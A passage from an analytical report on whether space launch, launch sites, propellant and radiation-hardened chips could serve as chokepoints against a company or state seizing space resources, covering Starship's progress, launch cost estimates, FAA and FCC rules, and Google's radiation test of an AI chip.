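SpaceX's lead is also recent. Wall (2026), in *Launch monster*, reported that the company had launched more satellites than everyone else in history combined, but by Kadoa's count it has carried only 19% of all the mass ever sent to orbit. By the same count, it launched 2,330 tonnes in 2025 and slowed to a rate of about 1,900 tonnes a year in 2026. Demand probably isn't weakening, since BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches Q2 2026* (2026) attributes a similar dip in the world's total to the schedules of a few large satellite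 networks.

SpaceX's own Starlink communications satellites made up 84% of the cargo it launched in 2025. Excluding Starlink, the world launched 909 tonnes that year, of which SpaceX carried about 370 tonnes, or 41%. That is a large share of the market for carrying other people's cargo, but it is far from a monopoly.

Much of the other 59% flies on government rockets or on rockets that fly rarely, which makes it less useful to a refused customer. Taylor, in *Satellite launch market 2025*, finds that commercial providers outside the two leaders increasingly offer either frequent launches of small satellites or occasional heavy launches, which limits competition to deploy large masses. Canales (2026), in *Every Constellation Is Now a Starship Derivative*, argues that launch has become the scarcest input in the satellite business, ahead of capital and radio spectrum, and that every operator's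 schedule now depends on Starship.

### Starship and its rivals in December 2026

Existing heavy rockets such as SpaceX's Falcon Heavy, Blue Origin's New Glenn and China's Long March 5B can each put more than 20 tonnes into low Earth orbit, but they fly a few times a year at most. SpaceX intends Starship to make heavy launch cheap and frequent by reusing both of its stages, the Super Heavy booster and the upper stage, called the ship. No orbital rocket has ever reused both stages. SpaceX's Falcon 9 reuses its booster but loses its upper stage on each flight.

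In May 2026 Forethought judged that Starship was the only vehicle on track to achieve the low costs and frequent flights that large orbital data centres would need, and put its closest competitors three to five years behind on key milestones. Starship had not yet reached orbit at the time. In July it released 20 Starlink satellites on a suborbital flight, according to Milbank's *Space Business Review* (2026). On 28 September it entered orbit for the first time and deployed 26 more. *SpaceX's Starship Rocket Does Its Job During First Orbital Flight* (Boyle, 2026) reported that one engine on each stage shut down early, but the rocket had enough thrust left to complete the mission.

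The next flight, on 13 and 14 November, passed a harder test when the launch tower in Texas caught the returning ship in its mechanical arms after about 22 and a half hours, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test, spacecraft caught by launch tower* (2026). SpaceX had planned to catch the booster too, but sent it into the sea for safety. Boyle (2026), in *SpaceX Launches Starship But Passes Up Booster Catch for Safety's Sake*, counts three earlier booster catches, so Forethought's description of them as "semi-routine" was generous.

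SpaceX has never flown a Starship upper stage twice, or caught both stages on the same flight. Lausson (2026) reports in *Le vol 16 de la fusée géante Starship devait marquer un tournant* that both stages will be new on the next flight. That flight was due in December, and the first launch from Florida may have to wait until February.

Blue Origin has had a much worse year. New Glenn first reached orbit in January 2025 and landed a booster that November. But on 28 May 2026, six days after Forethought published its comparison, a New Glenn exploded during an engine test. The explosion destroyed the rocket and damaged the only pad it could fly from (Tech Times, *Blue Origin Targets New Glenn Return in 2026*, 2026). By August the company had identified the cause and expected to have a fix within weeks (Phelan, *We May Finally Know Why New Glenn Exploded on the Launch Pad*, 2026). It also changed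 its launch equipment and aimed to fly again by the end of the year (Scott, *Blue Origin Adopts Hybrid Launch System After New Glenn Rocket Explosion*, 2026). Even when it flies, New Glenn carries only 45 tonnes and discards its upper stage. From 2021 to 2025 Blue Origin studied reusing that stage, then shelved the project.

China is developing reusable rockets and very large ones, mostly as separate projects. Two new Chinese rockets, Zhuque-3 and Long March 12A, reached orbit on their first flights in December 2025, but both boosters crashed instead of landing. China has probably recovered a booster since then. Milbank records the first successful capture of a first stage in a net, in July 2026. China chose this recovery method for its Long March 10 family. The largest Long March 10 should carry about 70 tonnes, and China is building it to land astronauts on the Moon by 2030. Long March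 9, designed to carry 150 tonnes, is the nearest match to Starship, but Forethought does not expect it to fly until 2030 to 2033.

On balance, events since May have lengthened SpaceX's lead. If Long March 9 keeps to that schedule, it will first reach orbit four to seven years after Starship did, and Blue Origin has no active plan for full reuse. Three years now looks too short, unless SpaceX struggles to reuse the ship. Delays are also normal across the industry. Of 20 launches and landings that Ars Technica's *Rocket Report* (2026) previewed for 2026, only one had happened by early July.

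### What a kilogram might cost

Forethought's estimate of future launch costs is simple enough to write in one line:

cost per kilogram = (B/b + S/s + F) / m

B is the cost of building a booster, and b is the number of flights it makes. S and s are the corresponding values for the ship. F is the cost of operations and refurbishment per flight, and m is the cargo mass in kilograms. Forethought assumes that a complete Starship costs $90 million to build, and its figures imply $60 million for the booster and $30 million for the ship.

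If both stages fly ten times, each flight uses up $6 million of booster and $3 million of ship. Another $5 million for operations brings the total to $14 million, and dividing by 150,000 kg gives about $93 per kilogram. The other cases are calculated the same way.

| Case | Flights per booster | Flights per ship | Operations per flight | Total per flight | Cargo (tonnes) | Cost per kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
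| No reuse | 1 | 1 | $5 million | $95 million | 200 | $475 |
| Booster reuse only | 10 | 1 | $5 million | $41 million | 180 | $228 |
| Early full reuse | 10 | 10 | $5 million | $14 million | 150 | $93 |
| Reuse like Falcon's | 25 | 25 | $4 million | $7.6 million | 150 | $51 |
| Very long lives | 100 | 100 | $2 million | $2.9 million | 150 | $19 |

Reusing vehicles can't eliminate the cost of propellant, about $0.9 million a flight, or of basic ground operations, perhaps $1.1 million. Together these set a floor of about $13 per kilogram. This is a theoretical limit, because reaching it would take vehicles that never wear out or need repair.

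The biggest saving in dollars comes before any reuse. Forethought estimates that launch costs about $1,500 per kilogram today, and that Starship would cost $475 per kilogram even if SpaceX threw the whole rocket away after each flight. That estimate assumes SpaceX can build a rocket for $90 million that lifts 200 tonnes. If the rocket costs twice as much to build, the figure without reuse rises to $925.

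In the ten-flight case, the cost per kilogram is most sensitive to cargo mass, because the whole cost of a flight is divided by it. Halving the cargo doubles the cost to $187 per kilogram, while doubling the build cost raises it to $153 and doubling the operations cost raises it to $127. Starship has not yet shown that it can carry 150 tonnes. If a new Starlink satellite weighs about two tonnes, as SpaceX has suggested, each of the last two flights carried 26 of them, or about 52 tonnes. A $14 million flight with that load would cost about $270 per kilogram. These were test flights, which SpaceX had good reasons not to fill, so their loads are weak evidence of Starship's limit.

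The cost also depends heavily on how many times the ship can be reused. If boosters fly ten times but ships only twice, the cost is $173 per kilogram. Forethought chose 25 flights with Falcon in mind, since one Falcon booster has flown more than 30 times and about 15 is typical. But Falcon boosters never reach orbital speed, whereas the ship does, and its underside gets hotter than 1,400°C on return. Elon Musk has called a reusable heat shield the "biggest remaining problem" for Starship. Extra repairs of $10 million after each flight would raise the cost in the ten-flight case from $93 to $160 per kilogram. With more reuse, operations become the larger part of the cost, and Forethought assumes they get cheaper with practice. If they stayed at $5 million a flight, the cost could never fall below $33 per kilogram.

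About $100 per kilogram is therefore a reasonable guess if SpaceX learns to reuse the ship without much repair and the ship can carry the full cargo claimed for it. A cost nearer $200 is quite possible for several years. Both figures are SpaceX's own costs and exclude development, launch towers and profit, so a customer might pay far more.

### Applying the five tests

Nobody can launch a large rocket in secret. Missile-warning satellites detect the heat of its exhaust, and radars on the ground track whatever reaches orbit. Jonathan's Space Pages lists even failed launches, including six in 2026 up to late September, four of them by China. Observers find it much harder to tell what a rocket is carrying.

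Governments can count flights exactly but tonnes only approximately. Kadoa uses two methods to add up the mass that European rockets have ever carried, and gets 1,565 tonnes with one and 1,416 with the other, though both use the same catalogue. An error of about 10% wouldn't matter much to a government enforcing a limit of thousands of tonnes a year, but it could hide the launch of a small factory.

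A launch company can refuse a customer at any time before lift-off, and the customer can't copy a rocket the way it could copy software. But SpaceX is already its own biggest customer, and only a government with power over it could stop it from launching for itself. China can ignore an American refusal because it has its own rockets.

The more a project needs to lift, the fewer launch suppliers it can rely on. Rockets other than SpaceX's carried a total of 537 tonnes in 2025. A project to land 100 tonnes on the Moon would need about 500 tonnes in low Earth orbit, so in principle it could do without SpaceX if it took nearly all of the other rockets' capacity for a year. A project that needed 100 times as much would need Starship or something like it. Heavy launch is therefore a strong chokepoint only for large projects, which would be a serious problem if a small seed factory were enough to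 start a seizure.

Some projects need launches for longer than others. In Forethought's model, an orbital data centre loses about 9% of its computing power each year as chips fail, and its owner replaces the whole centre after five years. An owner who stopped launching would lose most of their computing power within a decade. A factory on the Moon that made its own spare parts would need fewer flights every year, and eventually perhaps none.

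### Medium rockets, stockpiles and ambiguous cargo

A government that restricted only heavy rockets would miss most of today's launch industry. SpaceX built its lead almost entirely with Falcon 9, a medium rocket. Its 165 Falcon flights in 2025 carried about 14 tonnes each on average, so about 11 of them carry as much as one Starship with 150 tonnes of cargo. Smaller rockets can also launch a large object in pieces. Astronauts assembled the International Space Station, which weighs about 420 tonnes, in orbit from pieces that each fit on a much smaller rocket than Starship.

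Substituting smaller rockets has limits, though. Splitting a machine into pieces adds docking equipment and assembly work, and some things, such as a large furnace or pressure vessel, may not divide sensibly. Smaller rockets also need many more flights. In Forethought's slower scenario, about 1,095 Starship launches in 2031 put 4 gigawatts of data centres into orbit, a small fraction of what companies might build on the ground. Falcon 9 would need more than 11,000 flights to lift the same mass. China's satellites weighed 338 tons in 2025, according to Aviation Week, or less than four tons for each Chinese launch. At that average, China would need more than 400 launches to match ten Starships. Using its largest rockets more often would lower that number, but China would still need many more launches than ten. Medium rockets could therefore plausibly deliver a seed factory, but not a large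 industry built on Earth. A limit on total tonnes launched would cover cargo split among smaller rockets, which a limit on rocket size would miss.

Stockpiling is a bigger problem with reusable rockets than with expendable ones. A country that has stockpiled 20 expendable rockets can make only 20 flights. In Forethought's slower scenario, SpaceX has 18 Starships by 2031. If each lasted for 25 flights, the fleet could make 450 flights and carry 67,500 tonnes, about 25 times what the whole world launched in 2025. With six days between each vehicle's flights, this would take five months. (The scenario assumes even longer lives, since 1,095 launches by 18 ships come to about 61 each.) A ban on building or exporting new rockets would therefore come too late once a large fleet existed. The fleet would still need pads, propellant and spare parts, so a government could restrict those instead.

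The hardest cases involve cargo with more than one use. A research base and a seed factory might need the same excavators and furnaces, and a satellite with large solar panels might relay telephone calls or run AI models. Inspecting the cargo before launch wouldn't show which use was intended.

By the rocket equation, propellant makes up about four-fifths of the mass that starts from low Earth orbit on a trip to the Moon. If tanker flights carry that propellant up, most launches in a lunar campaign will look alike whatever its purpose. The number of tankers is still informative, because anyone who launches dozens of them is clearly planning to send a lot of mass a long way. Inspecting and questioning anyone who sends more than a set tonnage beyond low Earth orbit seems more workable than forbidding a list of machines, though it would also inconvenience many harmless projects.

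### Cheap launch and the first provider

Cheap launch makes a seizure affordable to more people. Jordan Stone's model of a Dyson swarm starts with an investment of $500 million. Spent entirely on launch, that sum would lift about 330 tonnes at $1,500 per kilogram, 5,400 tonnes at $93, and 9,800 tonnes at $51. At the lower prices, a large company and many governments might be able to attempt a project that only a superpower could attempt at today's costs.

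Forethought expects SpaceX to be the world's only low-cost heavy launch provider for several years once it can reuse the whole rocket. It suggests that the company could use those years to win the market for orbital data centres, build up the supply chain and secure good orbits, and so keep an advantage after competitors had similar rockets.

SpaceX also wouldn't have to pass its savings on to customers. If a full Starship cost $14 million to fly and SpaceX charged $1,500 per kilogram, it would make a profit of more than $200 million on each flight, and it could launch its own projects at cost. Outsiders could afford to launch little more than they can now, while SpaceX could lift about 16 times as much as they could for the same money. SpaceX could also refuse to carry their cargo. Stanford University warns that relying too heavily on one company could be risky for the US government. The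 risk is greater for anyone worried about a seizure, because SpaceX also owns a leading AI company.

Launch would be most effective as a chokepoint during those years. Whoever controlled SpaceX could set the pace of nearly all large projects in space, and even the 145 Starship launches a year that US regulators currently allow could carry eight times what the world launched in 2025. Competition would gradually take that power away. If Blue Origin or China developed a fully reusable heavy rocket, SpaceX could no longer dominate by controlling access, but a customer refused by one provider could go to another. Launch prices would probably fall too, so more actors could afford a seizure just as it became harder to deny them launch.

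## Launch sites, licences and propellant

Governments could still block launches even if rocket makers faced more competition. Every large rocket takes off from a country's territory or from a ship under its flag, and that country's government can forbid the launch. Governments could also restrict access to suitable launch sites and to the large amounts of propellant that rockets need. A launch company could get around some of these restrictions much more easily than others.

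### What the Outer Space Treaty asks of governments

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes each country responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private companies. The "appropriate" state must authorise and continually supervise a company's activities. The treaty does not define which state is appropriate, and several might qualify when a company from one country launches from another. It also does not list activities that a government must refuse to authorise.

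Article VII gives governments a financial reason to be careful. A state is liable for damage to other countries if it launches an object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. Under the Liability Convention of 1972, it must pay for damage on the ground or to aircraft even if nobody was at fault. But this liability covers events like crashes, so a government would owe nothing if one of its companies took a whole asteroid without causing such damage.

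Under Article VIII, the state that registers a space object keeps jurisdiction and control over it, so a satellite on the American register stays under American law wherever it goes. This gives the government the right to issue orders but no physical means of enforcing them, so its position is much stronger before launch than after.

The power to stop a company therefore lies mainly with its own government and the government of the country it launches from. Other countries can protest or claim compensation, and no international body licenses launches. A government that wanted to seize space resources itself would authorise its own missions.

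### American and Chinese licensing

In the United States, a 1984 law gives the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authority to license commercial launches from American soil and launches by US citizens elsewhere. According to the FAA's *SpaceX Starship Super Heavy Project at the Boca Chica Launch Site*, officials review public safety (including what the rocket is carrying), national security and foreign policy, insurance, and environmental effects. The law also lets the government halt a launch immediately if it would endanger the public or harm national security or foreign policy interests. An administration that thought a mission was the start of a seizure could plausibly stop it on those grounds without new authority from Congress.

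However, the same law also requires the agency to encourage and promote commercial launches, which is awkward when it might have to refuse them. According to an FAA policy statement (2026), the agency can waive even the requirement to hold a licence if that is in the public interest. The US government needs no FAA licence for launches it carries out itself.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses the radio frequencies that American commercial satellites use. An operator can't legally communicate with an unlicensed satellite, so the FCC has something close to a veto over American companies' satellites.

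No agency has clear authority over everything a company might do in space. In 2026 the FCC approved a test satellite from Reflect Orbital, a company that wants to reflect sunlight onto Earth. Objectors raised its effects on wildlife, aviation and astronomy, and the FCC replied that many of these issues fell outside its power to license communications. Morgan Lewis' *FAA and FCC Actions Signal Narrower Reviews for Commercial Space Activities* (2026), written by lawyers who advise the industry, predicts the same problem for missions to use space resources or manufacture things in space. A seed factory could be approved this way if the FAA checked that the rocket was safe and the FCC checked that the radio didn't cause interference, since neither would have to consider how large the factory would grow. This gap may close, because an executive order of August 2025 told the Commerce Department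 to design a process for missions that don't fit the existing rules.

China's control over its launch industry is more direct. Under rules dating from 2002, a private company needs a permit from the agency that oversees the defence industry. The state also owns CASC, the country's main launch contractor, and the military runs the main launch centres. Beijing can therefore order a launch stopped without a reason that would hold up in court, which gives it more power over private companies than Washington has. But if the Chinese state itself tried to seize space resources, no independent regulator could get in its way.

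### The cap on Starship launches

The clearest American limit on heavy launch is a set of annual caps on Starship flights. The caps totalled 145 flights in May 2026 and still do in December, but SpaceX has asked for a large increase.

| Site | Starship launches a year | Position in late 2026 | Tonnes a year, at 150 per flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starbase, Texas | 25 | Approved in 2025 | 3,750 |
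| Launch Complex 39A, Florida | 44 | Approved in January 2026 | 6,600 |
| Space Launch Complex 37, Florida | 76 | SpaceX has applied for an FAA licence | 11,400 |
| Total | 145 | | 21,750 |
| Starbase, proposed first phase | 100 | Under review | 15,000 |
| Starbase, proposed second phase | 456 | Under review | 68,400 |

The figure for Launch Complex 39A comes from an FAA decision of 29 January, summarised by PolicyRisk (2026). The figure for Space Launch Complex 37 comes only from a licence application, described in Bower's *Proposal* (2026), so 145 somewhat overstates what SpaceX is allowed to do today. Approving a site's annual total also does not authorise every flight within it. SpaceX needed a further licence for Starship's first trip to orbit in September (Aviation Week, *FAA Clears SpaceX For Starship 14 Flight*, 2026).

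A limit of 21,750 tonnes a year would not prevent a seed factory. If landing one tonne on the Moon takes five tonnes in low Earth orbit, SpaceX could still land more than 4,000 tonnes of equipment there each year. Even if each Starship carried only 52 tonnes, roughly what the latest test flights carried, SpaceX could launch about 7,500 tonnes a year, nearly three times what the world launched in 2025.

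The cap has not held SpaceX back so far either. Starship had flown 11 times by early 2026, according to Forethought, and its 15th flight was in November. SpaceX therefore made four flights in a year when Starbase alone could have hosted 25.

These numbers come from environmental reviews and were not chosen to limit one company's share of space. In each review, the FAA studies how a given number of flights would affect things like air quality and wildlife. The agency took about nine months to go from the first draft to the final document on raising Starbase's limit to 25. The review for Launch Complex 39A ran from a draft in August 2025 to a decision in January 2026, and Bergin's *FAA advances approval for up to 44 Starship launches from 39A* (2026) reports that the public comment period ended in late September.

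SpaceX now wants permission for 456 launches a year at Starbase, and the public can comment on the scope of the review of that request until 7 December 2026. With the Florida sites, the total would be 576 launches a year, carrying 86,400 tonnes. TecStudio's *SpaceX diz à FAA que regras de espaço aéreo, e não foguetes* (2026) reports that SpaceX has told the FAA that airspace rules, not a lack of rockets, prevent 10,000 launches a year. That many flights could carry 1.5 million tonnes.

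Airspace may limit launches for longer than wildlife or air quality concerns do. The FAA has to close the airspace along a rocket's path in case the rocket breaks up, and for Starship's ninth flight the closure covered part of the Bahamas and the Turks and Caicos Islands. Airlines would probably tolerate flying around these areas a few dozen times a year, but thousands of closures would give a powerful industry a reason to lobby against SpaceX. If Starship became as reliable as an airliner, the closures could shrink or end.

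### Delays and deregulation

Licensing has delayed Starship without stopping it. SpaceX said it was ready for the fifth test flight in early August 2024, but the FAA did not expect to finish its review until late November. After the company complained publicly, the FAA issued the licence on 12 October, and Starship flew the next day. FAA officials said that year that they took 151 days on average to issue a commercial space licence. A delay of a few months matters little to a project that would take years, unless the government keeps finding new reasons for delay.

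The delays also created pressure to weaken the reviews. The executive order of August 2025 directed the Transportation Department, which includes the FAA, to remove or speed up environmental reviews for launches. In July 2026 the FAA proposed waiving requirements under 13 environmental and natural-resource laws. According to Morgan Lewis, these requirements would generally not apply to commercial launch licences, so the FAA would not decide on waivers case by case. Flying's *Environmentalists Condemn ‘Obscene’ FAA Space Licensing Proposal* covers the opposition, and the final rule could well be challenged in court.

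If the rule survives, the annual caps will lose their main legal basis, but the government could still refuse a dangerous launch. The US Department of Transportation says it can waive a requirement only if that requirement isn't needed to protect public safety, property, national security or foreign policy. The government would therefore keep the authority most relevant to a seizure, but launch companies would no longer routinely have to justify expansion in advance. Instead, an official would have to notice a national security problem and act on it.

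### A million satellites

The FCC has shown that it can limit how many satellites a company deploys. In a January 2026 order, it let SpaceX add 7,500 second-generation Starlink satellites, for a total of 15,000, and deferred the company's request for more.

On 30 January SpaceX applied to launch up to a million satellites as orbital data centres. According to an FCC notice (2026), it called the system the "first step" towards a Kardashev II civilisation, meaning one that can use the full power of its star. A company is unlikely to announce an interest in most of the solar system's energy much more openly than this. The FCC treated the filing as a satellite licence application. It approved part of the application on 25 November and, according to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026), deferred the rest.

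The conditions of the FCC's approval encourage speed. SpaceX must deploy one satellite by November 2033, a tenth of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040, according to Smith's *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026). Such deadlines stop companies from holding unused frequencies that others could use. The FCC ruled that effects on the environment and astronomy were outside its jurisdiction, and it might well rule the same way on an objection that one company was taking too much of space.

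The FAA's launch caps would restrict SpaceX's project far more than the FCC's approval does. If each Starship carried 50 of these satellites, the 145 flights a year allowed under today's caps would deploy 7,250 a year, and deploying a million would take about 138 years. Meeting the FCC's last deadline could mean launching half a million satellites in two years, which would require 5,000 flights a year, about 34 times what the caps allow.

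Meanwhile the FCC is making it easier to get satellites approved. Under rules it adopted in 2026, it will presume that some applications are in the public interest if they meet certain criteria, Breaking Defense (2026) reported.

### What makes a site hard to replace

A launch site needs a clear path over water or empty land in the direction of launch, because boosters come down there and rockets sometimes explode. Most rockets head east to gain speed from Earth's rotation, but satellites for orbits in near-permanent sunlight, which suit data centres, have to launch roughly north or south.

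A launch site's latitude has only a small effect on the speed a rocket must supply. The ground moves east at 465 metres per second at the equator and about 418 at Starbase, so launching from the equator would save about 47 of the roughly 9,400 metres per second a rocket needs. Earth's rotation doesn't help a rocket reach an orbit that runs north to south. However, rockets launched far from the equator can't fly directly into orbits that stay over low latitudes.

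The equipment and permits are harder to replace. Starship needs a tower that can catch returning stages, a reinforced pad, and large tanks for very cold liquids. In August 2026 SpaceX announced a $100 billion site in Louisiana with ten pads, where it hopes to launch thousands of times a year. Construction should begin in 2027 and the first launch could follow in 2029, according to Louisiana Economic Development's *SpaceX Launches New Era of Commercial Spaceflight with $100 Billion Louisiana Campus*. That agency, which recruited SpaceX, credits a rare combination of plentiful natural gas, a huge amount of land, and a coast open to many launch directions. Even with its wealth and the state government's enthusiastic support, SpaceX expects to wait about three years for its first launch there, and nobody could build such a site in secret.

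Launching from a sea platform would free a company from neighbours and zoning rules more than from its own government. From 1999 to 2014 the Sea Launch consortium launched 36 rockets from a converted oil platform, most of them from the equator in the Pacific. Boeing was a partner and the home port was in California, so the consortium needed American licences, and in 1998 the State Department suspended Boeing's work on the project over the handling of rocket technology. SpaceX bought two oil rigs for Starship in 2020 and later sold them. China launches smaller rockets from ships, so the method works, but a platform for Starship would need a regular supply of propellant by sea and a port that would serve it.

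Launching from a friendly third country is a better alternative, though only a partial one. Rocket Lab, an American company, launches from New Zealand under licences from both governments. A company like this that moves abroad needs a second government's permission as well as Washington's. A foreign subsidiary launching from foreign soil, however, generally needs no FAA licence unless the host country has agreed to American jurisdiction. The parent company would still need permission under US export controls to send its rockets, or even its technical drawings, abroad, so Washington could block the move if it acted before the technology left.

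Starbase became a city in May 2025, and its mayor is a SpaceX executive. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, says it has about 500 residents and more than 4,000 SpaceX workers, and describes it as about as sovereign as a facility inside the United States can be. This is true of local politics, because SpaceX effectively holds the power over zoning and building permits that a city government normally has. But the mayor can't license a rocket or close airspace, and federal agents could occupy the launch pad.

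Land ownership may matter more than control of the town government. In Florida, SpaceX launches from land that belongs to NASA and the military, so the federal government is its landlord as well as its regulator. In Texas it launches from private land, and it plans to do the same in Louisiana. The Louisiana site covers 125,000 acres (Hong, *SpaceX says it’s building its largest spaceport yet*, 2026), about 130 times the area of the city of Starbase. SpaceX has also agreed to pay the local parish more than $820 million over 25 years, so local officials will have little reason to want fewer launches.

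### Launch sites as the place to control AI

Leicht argues that control over AI will shift to launch sites and their regulators if data centres move into orbit. Today a county can refuse to connect a data centre to the power grid, a state can regulate it, and protesters can stand outside it. Leicht sees these as some of the last ways ordinary politics can influence AI companies, because the companies depend less and less on human researchers and ordinary customers. A data centre in orbit would have no local community to object to it, and the remaining physical controls would belong to the FAA, the FCC and the few places with launch pads, such as Starbase.

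These officials would have much more control over the launch of new and replacement satellites than over satellites already in orbit. Leicht thinks ground stations would give them little extra leverage, since an operator that lost one could use another. But launch control would still matter for a long time, because operators would have to replace satellites as their chips failed. Leicht estimates that it takes about 250 launches to put up a gigawatt of computing, which is comparable to a very large data centre on the ground. The present cap would therefore allow about 0.6 gigawatts a year. A government that maintained the cap would keep most AI computing on Earth, where it can reach the chips.

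The argument depends on orbital data centres becoming cheap, which is uncertain. Forethought doubts that they will provide a meaningful share of computing before 2030, but thinks they could account for much or even most of the computing capacity that companies build throughout the 2030s. Leicht explicitly assumes that the engineering works, and lists cooling, communication between satellites and maintenance among the unsolved problems.

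Leicht also overlooks that having the power to refuse doesn't make an agency likely to use it. The FAA and FCC would hold a great deal of power over AI in this scenario, but both are narrowing what they review. As Leicht says, national officials can also ignore local protests more easily than county officials can. Concentrating control in Washington would make any refusal more effective, but it would also remove the many smaller authorities that might have refused when Washington wouldn't.

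Leicht's remedy is for other democracies to build their own launch sites. Norway, Sweden, Scotland, New Zealand, Canada and Australia have suitable stretches of ocean to their north or south. More launch sites would give other countries a better chance of keeping up with a leader in space, provided they could also get rockets. But they would not let those countries stop launches from Texas, and a company that one government had refused would have more places to try.

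### Propellant

Starship burns liquid methane and liquid oxygen. Forethought puts the cost of a full 4,500-tonne load at $900,000, or about $200 a tonne. For a launch carrying 150 tonnes of cargo, that comes to $6 per kilogram of cargo. A government tax that quadrupled the price of propellant would add only $18 per kilogram to the cost of launch, too little to deter anyone attempting to seize the solar system.

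The quantities of propellant are small by industrial standards. The engines use about 3.6 tonnes of oxygen for each tonne of methane, so a flight needs roughly 980 tonnes of methane and 3,520 of oxygen. At 145 flights a year, methane use would be about 142,000 tonnes, around 0.02% of what American gas producers extract. Even 10,000 flights would take little more than 1%. The 145 flights would also use about 1,400 tonnes of oxygen a day, which comes from the air. One large plant of the kind that serves refineries and steelworks can make several thousand tonnes a day. Because so many companies could supply propellant, a refusal by any one of them would achieve nothing.

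Delivery and storage are easier to interrupt. If a tanker truck carries 20 tonnes, one launch takes about 225 truckloads. At 456 launches a year, Starbase would need around 280 truckloads a day if all the propellant came by road. Oxygen has to stay below about −183°C and methane below about −162°C, so a site can't easily store enough for a long campaign. A government that blocked the road could probably stop launches within days or weeks.

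SpaceX plans to remove this weakness in Louisiana. Louisiana Economic Development's *SpaceX in Louisiana Fact Sheet* (2026) describes a "self-sustaining spaceport" with its own propellant plant, power station and deep-water port. The gas supply could still be cut off, but SpaceX could use the port to bring in methane by ship. One large gas carrier holds enough for about 75 flights.

Even where propellant deliveries can be blocked, blocking them adds little to the power to refuse a launch licence. A company that obeys the law will stop launching when it loses its licence. If a company keeps launching illegally, a government able to blockade the road could occupy the pad instead. Monitoring propellant facilities is more useful, because large new tanks and liquefaction plants would show months or years in advance that somebody was preparing to launch far more often.

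Some space propellants are much scarcer. Many electric thrusters, which push weakly but use propellant very efficiently, run on xenon. Xenon makes up only about one part in 11 million of the air, and the world produces just tens of tonnes a year, mostly as a by-product of very large oxygen plants. NASA's Psyche spacecraft, now on its way to a metal-rich asteroid, carries about a tonne of it. A project with hundreds of such spacecraft would need more xenon than the world produces in a year, and the few producers could refuse to sell. But the project could switch to another gas. SpaceX used krypton in its early Starlink satellites, then changed to argon, which is about 100,000 times more common in air than xenon. Argon thrusters are generally less efficient, so a refusal to sell xenon would make a deep-space project slower or heavier, but probably wouldn't stop it.

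## Radiation-hardened chips and AI compute

Machines in space need chips to control them. Chips weigh very little, so limits on launch tonnage would barely restrict them. They could still be a chokepoint if only a few suppliers made chips that survive in space, or if an off-world industry had to keep buying AI chips from Earth.

### What radiation does to chips

Fast charged particles come from the Sun and from distant exploding stars, and Earth's magnetic field traps many of them in belts around the planet. Some of the damage they do to electronics is gradual. Each particle that passes through a chip knocks electrons loose in its insulating layers and can leave a little positive charge trapped there. As the charge builds up, transistors leak current and switch at the wrong voltage, until the chip fails. Engineers measure the accumulated radiation dose in rads (one rad is 0.01 joules of absorbed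 energy per kilogram). The newest chips tend to tolerate larger doses than older ones because their insulating layers are thinner and trap less charge.

A single particle can also flip a bit, changing a stored 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. Forethought estimates that a chip like Nvidia's H100 would suffer hundreds of flips a day in low Earth orbit. These flips don't damage the hardware, and error-correcting codes, which store extra bits alongside the data, repair nearly all of them.

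Latch-up is rarer and more dangerous. A particle opens an unintended path between the chip's power supply and ground, and the resulting current can burn out the chip unless a protective circuit quickly cuts the power.

### Hardened chips and the rules for exporting them

Makers of radiation-hardened chips can build transistors on an insulating layer that blocks the latch-up path. They can also run three copies of a circuit and accept the majority answer. These methods make chips slower and more expensive, and the market is small. SoftwareSeni's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Space-1* describes hardened chips as expensive and usually one to several generations behind commercial ones, and finds that even the best can't run current AI models. NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, uses a hardened version of a processor found in Apple computers from the late 1990s. The small helicopter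 it carried used an ordinary phone chip and flew 72 times, although NASA had planned only five flights.

Few companies make radiation-hardened chips, but no single country controls the supply. BAE Systems, Honeywell and Microchip make them in the United States, and STMicroelectronics makes them in Europe. In China, CASC makes them at its own institute.

The US State Department controlled many hardened chips as munitions until 2014. Most are now on the Commerce Department's export control list, which covers chips that can withstand a total dose of 500,000 rad. A stricter entry for chips designed for spacecraft or military equipment starts at 100,000 rad if they also resist latch-up. Officials normally refuse licences to send chips covered by this entry to China. These thresholds suit equipment that has to survive a nuclear war or many years in the radiation belts. A shielded chip in a typical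 low orbit would absorb only about 750 rad in five years, so a chip with a tolerance far below the thresholds might still work there.

Hardened chips are therefore a weak chokepoint. Refusing to sell them might delay a small country's first deep-space mission, but China can make its own, and an American company can buy them at home. They are also small enough to smuggle. More importantly, a space project may not need many of them.

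### Google's test of an ordinary AI chip

The best public evidence comes from Google's Project Suncatcher, a plan for orbital data centres, which are one or more satellites carrying solar-powered AI chips. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) describes satellites that would carry TPUs, the AI chips Google designs for its own data centres, in an orbit with almost constant sunlight. Lasers would link the satellites and radiators would cool them.

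The researchers put a TPU called Trillium and its host server in a beam of 67 MeV protons to imitate the radiation in that orbit. They estimated that a chip shielded by the equivalent of 10 mm of aluminium would absorb about 150 rad a year, or 750 rad over a five-year mission. The chip's high-bandwidth memory began to behave irregularly at 2,000 rad, almost three times the five-year dose. Everything else, including complete AI workloads, kept working up to the highest dose they tried, 15,000 rad, which is 20 times the five-year dose. Nothing failed permanently because of accumulated dose.

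The memory had an error that its error-correcting codes couldn't fix about once every 50 rad, which would mean three a year for each chip in orbit. That is at least 30 times Forethought's estimate of 0.01 to 0.1 a year for an H100-class chip. The chips differ, but the measured rate deserves more weight. That rate is still harmless for inference, which means running a finished model, because Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculate that only about one inference in 10 million would fail. Training is harder, because thousands of chips work on the same calculation for weeks. A cluster of 16,384 chips would have an uncorrectable error about every 11 minutes, and the researchers say that the effect on training needs more study.

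The test is also weak evidence about latch-up. Only one chip received the full 15,000 rad, about a century's dose in that orbit. Even if it suffered no destructive latch-up, that would only rule out a rate above roughly 3% a year (at 95% confidence). The beam also contained only protons, while cosmic rays include nuclei as heavy as iron, which deposit far more energy along their tracks and are more likely to cause latch-up.

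### Chips already in orbit

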